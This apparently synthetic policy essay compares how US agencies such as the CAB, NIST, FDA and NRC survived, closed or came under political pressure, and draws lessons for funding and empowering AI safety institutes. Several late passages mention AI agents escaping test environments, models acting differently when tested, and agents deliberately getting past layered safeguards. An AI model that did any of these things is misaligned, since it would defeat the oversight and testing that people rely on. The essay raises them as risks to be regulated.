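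That was more than sixty times the board's budget, so saving public money was a very small part of the case for closing it. GAO presented its figures as an indication of scale because they relied on assumptions about how airlines would behave, and it noted that cheaper flights would be more crowded. By then the board itself had concluded that its form of regulation no longer served the public.

Other parts of the government had spent years arguing for looser rules. Shane recalls in *The New DOT Takes on Transportation Regulatory Policy* that the young Department of Transportation sent lawyers and economists to make that case in 29 of the board's proceedings within three years. Senate hearings in 1975 then brought the issue to a wider public.

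Airlines were divided over deregulation. *Airlines fly different directions on deregulation* (1977) reports that most regional airlines opposed the bill, and that the association of small local carriers asked Congress to try deregulation on the busiest routes first. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences*, opponents also included major airlines, unions worried about non-union labour, and safety advocates. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 anyway. A few years later, the airlines asked for the Civil Aeronautics Board to be abolished early because they feared it would start regulating them again.

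The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in stages. Most of the board's authority over domestic routes expired at the end of 1981 and its authority over domestic fares a year later, on the schedule GAO set out in 1980. The board closed on 1 January 1985. The Department of Transportation took over its work on international flights and subsidies for small airports, along with many of the remaining staff.

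The 1978 act did not say who would enforce consumer protections, such as the rules on lost baggage, overbooked flights and discrimination against disabled passengers, once the board closed. Less than seven months before the board was due to close, GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) warned that some of these protections would lapse and others would have nobody to enforce them. Congress passed a law transferring the board's remaining functions later that year. Passengers had sent the board 10,332 complaints in 1984, and the U.S. Department of Transportation took over reporting complaints in March 1985 with *Airline Consumer Complaint Report Shows 14% Increase in 1984* (1985).

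Safety regulation continued with a few adjustments after the Civil Aeronautics Board closed. Three days after the closure, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 38 Certification and Operating Requirements* (1985) extended an interim rule that the agency had written to deal with deregulation and the end of the board. The FAA's staff fell from 57,494 in 1978 to 47,138 in 1985, mostly because President Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

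Most economists consider the board's end a gain for the public. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that average fares fell by more than a third, after inflation, between 1977 and 1992. Better aircraft had already been making flights cheaper before 1978, so deregulation does not account for the whole drop. Its drawbacks were that some smaller cities lost flights and that Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am went bankrupt. But if the board had survived by protecting those airlines, it would have been a poor model for other institutions.

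### What separated the survivors

The table compares NIST with the three other bodies at the time when each was under threat.

| Body | Legal duties | Who would lose at once | Political support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Mines, 1995 | Research and statistics; inspection had moved elsewhere | Few outside its own staff | Operators and the union, mainly for safety research |
| OTA, 1995 | Advice to Congress on request | Committees with studies under way | Members of both parties, but too few |
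| CAB, 1978 | Approval of routes and fares | Established airlines | Most major airlines and unions, against reformers in both parties |
| NIST, 1995 | Measurement standards; computer security for civilian agencies | Calibration customers and companies receiving grants | Hollings, manufacturers, and members with centres in their states |

The Bureau of Mines and OTA fit the pattern of the earlier sections. Neither issued approvals that anyone needed to stay in business or had much income from users. NIST had a wider range of customers and patrons, and its critics in Congress could target its grants without affecting its laboratories.

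The CAB is an exception because it closed even though its legal power over airlines was at least as strong as the FDA's over drug companies. The airlines also had good reason to defend it. This protected the CAB for forty years, until politicians of both parties decided that the approvals themselves were doing harm. An agency is hard to cut while it has a legal duty to carry out, but having that duty does little to persuade a legislature to keep it in law.

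Three closures are too few to establish a general rule. Suppose that half of all agencies have no users who would lose money immediately if the agency closed, and that this has no effect on survival. Of three closed agencies picked at random, at least two would lack such users half the time, so the pattern in the table could easily be chance. The same Congress also closed two of the agencies in the same year, so those closures are hardly independent evidence.

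These cases were also not chosen at random, since the four main agencies were included because they lasted and the three closed ones because they are well known. Lewis similarly notes that older agencies seem durable partly because few people remember the ones that ended, such as the Grain Futures Administration. His much larger sample suggests that a statute protects an agency, but these cases cannot show whether it does, because Congress had created all three closed agencies by law.

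### How to tell when the job is finished

A legislature cannot tell from a record of few problems whether an agency has finished its job, but it can look at places outside the agency's authority for comparison. Passengers on flights within California, for example, did well without the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection. Such comparisons need care because these places may differ in other ways, and the FAA still regulated the California airlines.

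If an agency regulates the whole country, the legislature can look at the problems its staff still find. The FDA still turns down many drug applications in the first round of review, which suggests that some companies submit evidence with serious gaps. Somebody outside the agency should judge how serious the findings are, because staff can always produce a long list of paperwork errors. A low number of findings would still be ambiguous, since companies may behave well only because they expect a check. Examining some products that the agency does not check would help. The FAA's 2025 rule, which lets makers of more light aircraft declare that their aircraft meet industry standards, will eventually allow such a comparison.

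A legislature can also withdraw an agency's powers gradually, as Congress did with the CAB. This worked because airlines sell millions of tickets, so higher fares or cancelled routes would have been obvious within months. It works badly for agencies that prevent rare disasters. Suppose an agency keeps the rate of serious accidents at 0.02 a year, and without it the rate would be 0.1. If the legislature suspends the agency for four years, the chance of no accident is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. If the agency had made no difference and the rate stayed at 0.02, the chance would be 92 per cent. Four years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the agency was unnecessary, and the suspension would have carried a one-in-three risk of at least one accident. Near misses would give an earlier warning if someone still collected reports of them.

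The legislature should decide separately what happens to each of an agency's functions. In its 1984 review, GAO asked whether each consumer rule was still needed, who would take it over, whether that required a new law, and whether the new arrangement would leave gaps or overlaps. The Bureau of Mines closure passed part of this test, because the safety researchers moved with their work. OTA's closure failed it because Congress gave none of the office's staff or $22m budget to the bodies that Packard had named as possible replacements.

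The answer should also depend on how easily the legislature could reverse a mistake. If deregulation had gone badly, Congress could have restored control of air fares fairly quickly, because the airlines would still have existed. Rebuilding a team of experts takes much longer. GAO did not plan a science office about as large as OTA until 24 years after OTA closed.

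## Independence from industry and from elected officials

An agency can keep its powers, money and experts and still fail if outsiders decide what those experts may conclude. The outsiders may be the companies it oversees, as in regulatory capture, or ministers or a president. Both groups can apply pressure more easily when few people are watching. The agency then hears mainly from companies, as Bernstein argued, and a minister who pressures an obscure laboratory can expect little press coverage.

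### Why governments separated promotion from regulation

In 1956, when the Atomic Energy Commission still both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisory committee reported that there was too little evidence that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The commission withheld the report and granted a construction permit. In 1957 Congress responded by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on such applications. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

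The commission kept quiet again in 1965, when a new study of a large reactor accident predicted far more deaths than the study the commission had published in 1957. It released the papers only in 1973, a year before Congress voted to split up the commission.

Even honest officials have a reason to give a questionable design the benefit of the doubt if their organisation's success depends on how many reactors companies build. The argument for having one agency both promote and regulate a technology is that somebody has to weigh its benefits against its risks. A regulator responsible only for safety may be too cautious, as critics said of the FDA in the 1970s. But a legislature can weigh benefits against risks when it decides how safe a product must be, and leave the regulator to judge whether the product meets that standard.

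The FAA had a duty to promote civil aviation until 1996. On 11 May that year, a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB had recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishers for such holds in 1988, but the FAA had rejected them as too expensive. After the crash, federal officials assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but grounded the airline five weeks later. In October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry and made safety the agency's highest priority.

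The change did not prevent the FAA's failures over the 737 MAX, which a House committee called regulatory capture 24 years after the change. Separating the two jobs removes one motive for leniency, but a regulator can still depend on a company for information and staff.

### Japan's quiet years before Fukushima

Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and officials moved between the agency and the ministry's other offices. In 2000, an inspector reported that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage at its reactors. The authorities gave his name to the company and took two years to make the matter public.

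On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and said that the industry had captured its regulators. It reported these warnings from the years before:

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Government advisers considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power | They asked the utilities to help write the explanation of why this was unnecessary |
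| 2006 | The safety agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami above ground level at the plant could cut off all power | The agency did not order any changes |
| 2008 | TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres | Managers asked for more research; the agency received the figure four days before the accident |

A separate government-appointed inquiry put more emphasis on overconfidence. Utilities and officials had told the public for years that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. New precautions would have implied that one could, so the good safety record became a reason to reject them.

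The regulator was only part of the problem at Fukushima Daiichi. The Onagawa plant, further north, had the same regulator and faced a tsunami of similar height, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. A weak regulator does the most harm when a company has made a bad decision that nobody else will correct.

In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission outside the industry ministry. The authority's rules restrict staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024, it formally refused to let a reactor restart for the first time, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor, which is at Tsuruga.

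### The battery additive affair

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, came under pressure from its own government in 1953. Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold AD-X2, a powder of sodium and magnesium sulphates that was supposed to revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau had tested such additives for decades without finding one that worked. Its staff compared batteries treated with AD-X2 to similar untreated ones and found no useful difference. The test needed untreated batteries because a worn-out battery often improves after a long, slow recharge, even without a powder.

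Ritchie had satisfied customers, and more than twenty senators took up his complaints. A Senate committee asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run its own tests of the powder, which showed some differences between treated and untreated batteries. The committee presented the results as support for Ritchie, although the testers had not said that the powder helped drivers.

Relying on the bureau's tests, the Post Office barred Ritchie from doing business by mail in February 1953. President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had the ban suspended and in March forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told senators he was no scientist, but that the bureau had ignored "the play of the marketplace".

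Scientific societies protested, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the bureau's staff might leave. On 17 April, the day before Astin was due to go, Weeks kept him on while the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body of leading scientists, reviewed the battery tests. Weeks made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn the academy's committee called the bureau's work excellent and agreed that AD-X2 was worthless. Astin remained director until 1969.

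The scientists saved the director and the bureau's reputation, but Ritchie kept selling the powder. The Post Office never restored its ban, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dismissed its case against his advertising.

### The White House and the NRC

The NRC's commissioners had more legal protection than Astin. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

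The president first took control of independent agencies' rules. A February 2025 order made the agencies send significant regulations to the White House before publishing them. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the president decides if the NRC and the White House cannot agree on a rule. The public sees a draft only after the White House review. These reviews have also slowed some work that the industry wanted. The NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

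In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 May, Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the downsides of such caution. He also suggested that it prolonged reviews to collect more hourly fees, although the fees do not increase its total budget. He ordered the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months and to include "facilitating nuclear power" in its mission, which restores part of the Atomic Energy Commission's double role. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

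The order also took a side in a scientific dispute. Radiation rules generally assume that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, so that no dose is completely safe:

extra risk = *k* × dose

A common estimate of *k* is about 5 per cent per sievert. A dose of 0.001 sieverts, the NRC's yearly limit for a member of the public, would then add a risk of about 1 in 20,000. An effect that small is almost impossible to measure, so scientists estimate it from people who received much larger doses, and they can reasonably disagree about the method. A president can reasonably ask a regulator to revisit the question, but Trump's order declared the models flawed before telling the NRC to reconsider them, which made it harder for staff to conclude that the models were sound.

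Three weeks later, on Friday 13 June, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, to tell him he had been fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025) quotes Hanson as saying he was removed without cause and "contrary to existing law". According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Trump's team said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

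The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports nuclear power, warned that arbitrary removals would create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. Three senators pointed to the legal limits on removal in *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson*, but Hanson did not get his job back.

Officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, gained influence inside the NRC. One of them, Seth Cohen, sits on the committee that steers the NRC's reforms. At a 2025 meeting, according to records ProPublica obtained, Cohen told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that Cohen had spoken of the agency more or less rubber-stamping reactors that other departments had approved. Wright said he had objected. Camacho also quotes an unnamed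 person who thought Wright had misrepresented a proposal for simultaneous reviews.

Reactor companies had influence as well. ProPublica found that several saw drafts of Trump's nuclear orders and could suggest changes. Cohen also handed out one start-up's hats at the NRC until the agency's ethics officials warned him about it. Political control and industry capture are hard to separate here, because companies that could not persuade the NRC's staff could go to the White House instead.

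Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this isn't necessarily a problem. Presidents have always chosen its chairman, and Congress sets its budget. Supporters of the changes also say that rules written for very large reactors suit small ones badly. Judi Greenwald, who runs a group that promotes nuclear energy, wants faster licensing too, but told ProPublica that she would like the NRC to regain more of its independence. Participants in a February 2026 discussion, summarised in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, thought that support for nuclear power could fall if the public lost confidence in the regulator.

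In January 2026, Trump replaced Wright as chairman with Ho Nieh, who had joined the commission the month before. The commission now has three Republicans and two Democrats. Nieh said in June that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026) and denied that faster licensing was compromising safety.

The rewrite covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In July 2026 the NRC proposed fixed thresholds to replace its requirement that companies keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In October it finished its first major reactor rule under the order. The rule lets applicants use test data from military and Energy Department projects. The order's deadline for completing the whole rewrite passed on 23 November.

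### The Supreme Court's ruling

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed most of what was left of the commissioners' protection from dismissal. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her work there did not fit his priorities. Six of the nine justices ruled that he was entitled to do so and overruled a 1935 precedent.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use it act on the president's behalf. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can dismiss them. The FTC's members use executive power when they write binding rules and take companies to court, so the president may remove them at will.

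The decision directly covers only the FTC. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) says the ruling applies by extension to the NRC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious, but treats similar protections at other agencies as precarious. The NRC writes binding rules and licenses reactors, so it would be hard to argue that it does not use executive power. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its history.

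Chief Justice Roberts argued that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. This is partly persuasive, since Congress controls the NRC's budget. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor defended the structure of the boards that regulate nuclear energy and consumer products as a way to deal with complex problems, News From The States reports. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, accepted that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power without their protections from the president. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take that power back.

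Congress can still require more votes before a commission acts. No more than three of the NRC's five members may belong to one party, so a four-vote rule would force the majority to win over at least one commissioner from outside its party. But the president could dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty, as has happened at the FTC, and the commission would then lack the four votes it needs to decide anything.

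The ruling changes little for the FDA, the FAA and NIST, because the president could already dismiss their heads.

### Changes at the top of the FDA

Politicians have occasionally overruled the FDA's decisions about particular drugs. In December 2011 the agency's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to let girls of any age buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, but President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to refuse. In April 2013 a federal judge called Sebelius's decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The agency approved unrestricted sales that June. The courts could correct the decision because the drug law requires reasons based on evidence, but the correction took 18 months.

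Since 2025 the pressure has fallen more on the FDA's leaders. Peter Marks, its head of vaccines, resigned in March 2025 after officials told him to leave or be fired. He wrote that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, did not want truth and transparency. At least four people led the agency's main drug centre that year. One of them, Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist with 26 years at the agency, announced his retirement about three weeks after his appointment. Makary left in May 2026, and the agency under Kyle Diamantas then disowned several of Makary's policies.

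The turnover has made the FDA's policies less predictable. A company planning a five-year trial needs to know what evidence the agency will want at the end, and probably cares more about that than about who runs it.

### The US AI centre moves towards the White House

The AI centre inside NIST has none of the FDA's legal powers, and it lost two directors in 2026. The administration dismissed the first within days of hiring him, and the second resigned.

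The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, such as the comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones that it released in September 2025. ABC News reported that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why.

White House officials had been involved in running the centre since about April. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says that the commerce secretary had invited the White House's science adviser and its national cyber director to manage it jointly. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report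 informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that are inconvenient for AI companies. There is no public evidence that it has done so. But a White House that wants American companies to win a race with China has a reason to dislike a report that an American model is dangerous. If such a report were not published, outsiders could not tell whether it existed.

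Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which is plausible for such a small office. A warning that reaches the president's advisers before a model's release may also do more good than a report that only specialists read. However, an office that owes its importance to one president's support can lose that importance when the president leaves or loses interest. The centre could work closely with the White House and still publish its methods and results, with sensitive details removed.

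All this happened while AI was constantly in the news, so low public attention cannot be the only explanation for political pressure. Attention may even increase the pressure, because the findings then matter more to the government. Low attention probably has more effect on whether anyone resists the pressure than on whether it occurs.

### Which protections held

Laws protected agencies' duties better than they protected their leaders. The FDA kept its veto and standard of proof through changes of leadership. The NRC's safety committee survived because Congress had made it compulsory after the Fermi 1 dispute. Committees with weaker legal protection did worse. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* cites a count of more than 100 science-related advisory committees that the second Trump administration has closed. The White House called them redundant, unnecessary or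 ineffective.

Support from outside scientists helped Astin keep his job in 1953 but did not help Hanson in 2025. Weeks had little at stake in a battery powder, and an independent review let him back down without embarrassment. Trump wanted control of the NRC, so protests gave him no reason to change course. Some nuclear companies also wanted the changes, which left the industry less united than the scientists had been in 1953. Support from scientists seems much more likely to reverse a minister's blunder in a technical dispute than a president's deliberate plan.

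Published results helped because those allies could check them. The academy's committee could examine the bureau's battery data and judge whether the tests were sound. The NRC still publishes a great deal, but the White House now shapes its draft rules before outsiders see them. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress asked the NRC for every formal objection its staff had filed against the reforms, but as members of the minority party they could not force it to answer. The AI centre currently has no new public assessments for an outside reviewer to examine.

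## What an AI institute could adopt, and where the comparison fails

No law makes an AI developer wait for an institute's test results, and ministers or legislators can cut an institute's budget without stopping any company's business. The older agencies' methods could help with both problems, though some depend on features of drugs, aircraft and reactors that AI lacks.

### A duty to test models

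In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a system for testing AI models before release that loosely resembles the FDA's review of new drugs. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to a new standards body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States. The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is overseen by a government regulator. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

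Much depends on whether the developer can release the model anyway when the 30 days run out, as drug companies could before 1962. If it has to wait, it will want the testers to be well staffed. But a small office will then be delaying products that millions of people use, and will come under great pressure to let them be released.

Some campaigners want the government to hold the veto. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a British regulator that would license developers above certain levels of computing power and ability. The group says the government has already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. In September, the American campaign group ARI and its allies asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee asks ministers whether voluntary commitments are still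 enough after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell thought that simply copying FDA approval would work badly for AI. A drug is a definite substance, but developers adjust a model after release and other companies build it into their own products, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved or who is responsible for it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and the harms may spread far beyond the customer. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule approval out, and they expected that better tests and experience with lighter regulation could remove some of these difficulties.

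The speed of change makes approval harder still. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports figures from AISI on the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. That length had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. At five months, the increase over a year is

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

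or more than fivefold. A drug is the same molecule at the end of a ten-month review, but a model that spent ten months under review would be badly out of date before anyone could use it. The results would also say little about its successor.

A veto over releases comes too late for some dangers. A drug in storage harms nobody, but an AI agent can break out of a test environment before its developer has sold it to anyone. The veto would also miss some models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. If only the makers of closed models obeyed the veto, it would give everyone else perhaps half a year to prepare.

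Developers might also cooperate less with AISI if it had the power to demand access and impose fines. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. The FAA had a similar problem with pilots' reports and solved it by letting NASA collect them. Parliament could likewise give those powers to a separate regulator and leave the testing to AISI. Developers would still be a little warier of AISI than they are now, because its findings could lead to a fine.

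An institute doesn't need a veto to become necessary to companies. NIST became necessary when another agency required power stations to use its services. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something similar for Britain. AISI would help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. If electricity companies had to use certified testers, those testers would need AISI's methods. That demand would continue through a quiet period because the electricity companies would still be buying software.

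The main obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure a model's safety. According to Nguyen and colleagues, AI testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results, as NIST would, and models soon reach the maximum score on the tests. They add that a certificate for one date means little when the system keeps changing, so they recommend certifying the developer's processes and monitoring the system continuously. But the FAA also relied on checking Boeing's processes, and it missed the flaws in MCAS. A model may also behave better because it is being tested, a problem NIST doesn't have when it measures blood serum.

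### Bills for the US centre

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in June, would write the US centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text before the House Science Committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up the centre inside NIST.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20m a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. FedScoop reports that the centre had received $10m in each of the previous three years. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called $20m insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100m, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the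 centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill had not become law by early December, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Judging by Lewis's data, a statute would probably help the centre survive, but it would not guarantee any money. Authorising $20m only permits Congress to provide it, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed while its statute was still in force. The $20m is also less than the $28m the administration requested for the centre in 2027, so the bill could hold the budget down if Congress treated its figure as a ceiling.

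Two other proposals would put the centre into law. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary of a Senate bill from February, describes a centre whose work with companies would be mostly voluntary. The bill would let NIST keep using special hiring powers for technical experts until 2035. A larger House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combines the centre with rules on the most advanced models and, as Roll Call reports, would override many state AI laws. ARI and its allies oppose trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. If the draft became the main route to legislation, the centre's legal future could depend on the dispute over state laws, which has little to do with the centre itself.

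### Grants and fees

AISI's planned grant is a flat £60m a year. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year from 2026/27, the grant for 2029/30 will be worth

£60m ÷ 1.03³ ≈ £55m

in first-year prices. That is a cut of about 8 per cent, and no minister has to announce it. If the cost of employing AI specialists rises by 10 per cent a year instead, £60m will buy only as much of their time as £45m did at the start. The extra £120m that the Treasury has since promised more than fills the gap, but it is a fixed sum too.

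Fees could grow with the number of models that need testing, and the companies could easily afford them. If five developers split a £60m budget equally, each would pay £12m. But drug companies accepted fees because they wanted faster decisions. No AI developer has to wait for a decision from AISI, so the institute currently has little to offer in return.

A fee system would also have very few payers. The NRC divides its shared costs among 94 reactors, while each of five AI developers would supply a fifth of an institute's income. Any of them could win easier tests by threatening to leave. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. They would have companies pay for shared testing tools but not for any work on the standards themselves. As a warning,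 they cite the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

To compare the designs, suppose an institute spends £60m a year, half of it on misalignment. The danger then recedes and the misalignment work halves, so the institute needs only £45m. At the same time, one of five equal-sized developers leaves the country's market. The table shows the institute's income if nobody changes the rules. In the last design, the law requires the institute to test new models and guarantees it £40m a year, adjusted for inflation. Ministers decide on any funding above that.

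| Design | Income afterwards | Each developer pays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grant of £60m | £60m | Nothing | Ministers can cut far more than the £15m the institute no longer needs |
| Fee of £12m per developer | £48m | £12m | If a second developer leaves, income falls to £36m |
| Fees that must total £60m | £60m | £15m | Four developers pay 25% more for less work |
| Legal duty with a £40m floor | At least £40m | Nothing | The floor becomes the normal budget |

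The flat grant provides the most money, but only until the next spending review. By then the institute would have less work to do, and no company would need it. The £12m fee covers the remaining work mainly because the developers are equal in size. If they paid in proportion to their revenue and the one that left had supplied 40 per cent, income would fall to £36m, £9m less than the institute needs.

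If an AI institute fixed the total it collects from developers, it would face a more severe version of the NRC's problem with reactor closures, because each developer would supply a much larger share of the institute's income than a single reactor does of the NRC's.

The floor gives the best protection against ministers who have lost interest. The institute would still have to argue for its last £5m, but that is much easier than defending the whole budget every year. Parliament could lower or repeal the floor, but would have to do so openly. Parliament would also need to revise the figure as the work changed, or the floor would end up as far below the real budget as the FDA's is. A sensible combination would be a floor that pays for the permanent staff and a fee for each evaluation. If a developer left, the institute would lose that developer's fees, but would no longer have to do the work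 they paid for.

### Staff and outside testers

The pay gap with industry is far wider in AI than at the FDA. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the salary limit for most US government staff, and senior researchers at least five times the limit. The limit was a little under $200,000 in 2025, which puts pay for those senior researchers at close to $1m or more, while the FDA's special salaries stop at $400,000.

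The federation proposes a national AI laboratory that the Department of Commerce would fund and an outside organisation would run, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. It could recruit outside civil service hiring rules and, unlike many companies, let researchers publish. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130m. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. The laboratory would still depend on appropriations, and the government would need its own experts to judge the work. The federation would give that job to the centre inside NIST.

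AISI has recruited good technical staff despite paying less than industry, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri count among its successes. Part of the attraction is probably the chance to examine models before their public release. If so, a long interruption of access would make it harder to keep those staff, as well as stopping some of AISI's tests.

No institute can test everything itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to check. The paper concludes that governments should run the most safety-critical AI tests themselves, especially those that require looking inside the model. Private firms under public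 supervision could check a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, while AISI now has about a hundred technical staff.

The study describes how governments have divided the work but does not measure how well the division performs. It lists aircraft certification as an example of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA left most of its checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Like the FAA, an AI institute would need enough senior people to choose which claims to check for itself. They might ask why a new model refuses dangerous requests less often, or whether the developer released the same version it tested.

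Who chooses a private tester also affects how honest its results are. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers, using money from an industry fee. This would fix a weakness in Clark and Hadfield's scheme, in which each developer hires its own private regulator. However, developers would opt in to the fee, and they have less reason to do so if they have something to hide.

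### Reports of near misses

In June the House science committee also approved a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems. NIST is well placed to do this because, like NASA in aviation, it has no power to punish those who would report to it.

Removing names from incident reports would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only five leading AI developers, so a few technical details could reveal which company had the incident. Confidential reports would probably work better for individual employees than for companies. A legal duty to report seems more promising for serious incidents. The Prime Minister's Office says Andy Burnham wants other countries to adopt principles that include prompt reporting. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential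 services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it might not cover an agent that escaped from a developer's own test environment.

An institute would also struggle to copy the NRC's calculations. NRC staff know roughly how often a diesel generator fails, and the generator is not trying to fail. Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI agent and serious harm, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

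0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

But an agent that has deliberately got past the first safeguard may well try to get past the others. If each of those then fails half the time, the chance is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 in 40

which is 25 times higher. Nobody has good figures for any of these probabilities, so a precise-looking risk number would be misleading. It would be more honest to grade incidents by how many safeguards failed and what stopped the agent in the end. The institute should also decide in advance which grade requires a response, as the FAA had failed to do before the collision near Washington.

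### A wider mission

Even if an AI institute kept to work that suits a neutral tester, as NIST mostly has, it would have a good deal left to do if misalignment proved manageable:

- testing whether models help with cyberattacks, crime, or chemical and biological weapons, and whether safeguards prevent this
- following open models, which their makers cannot withdraw
- measuring how well AI systems persuade people, a subject on which AISI has published in *Science*
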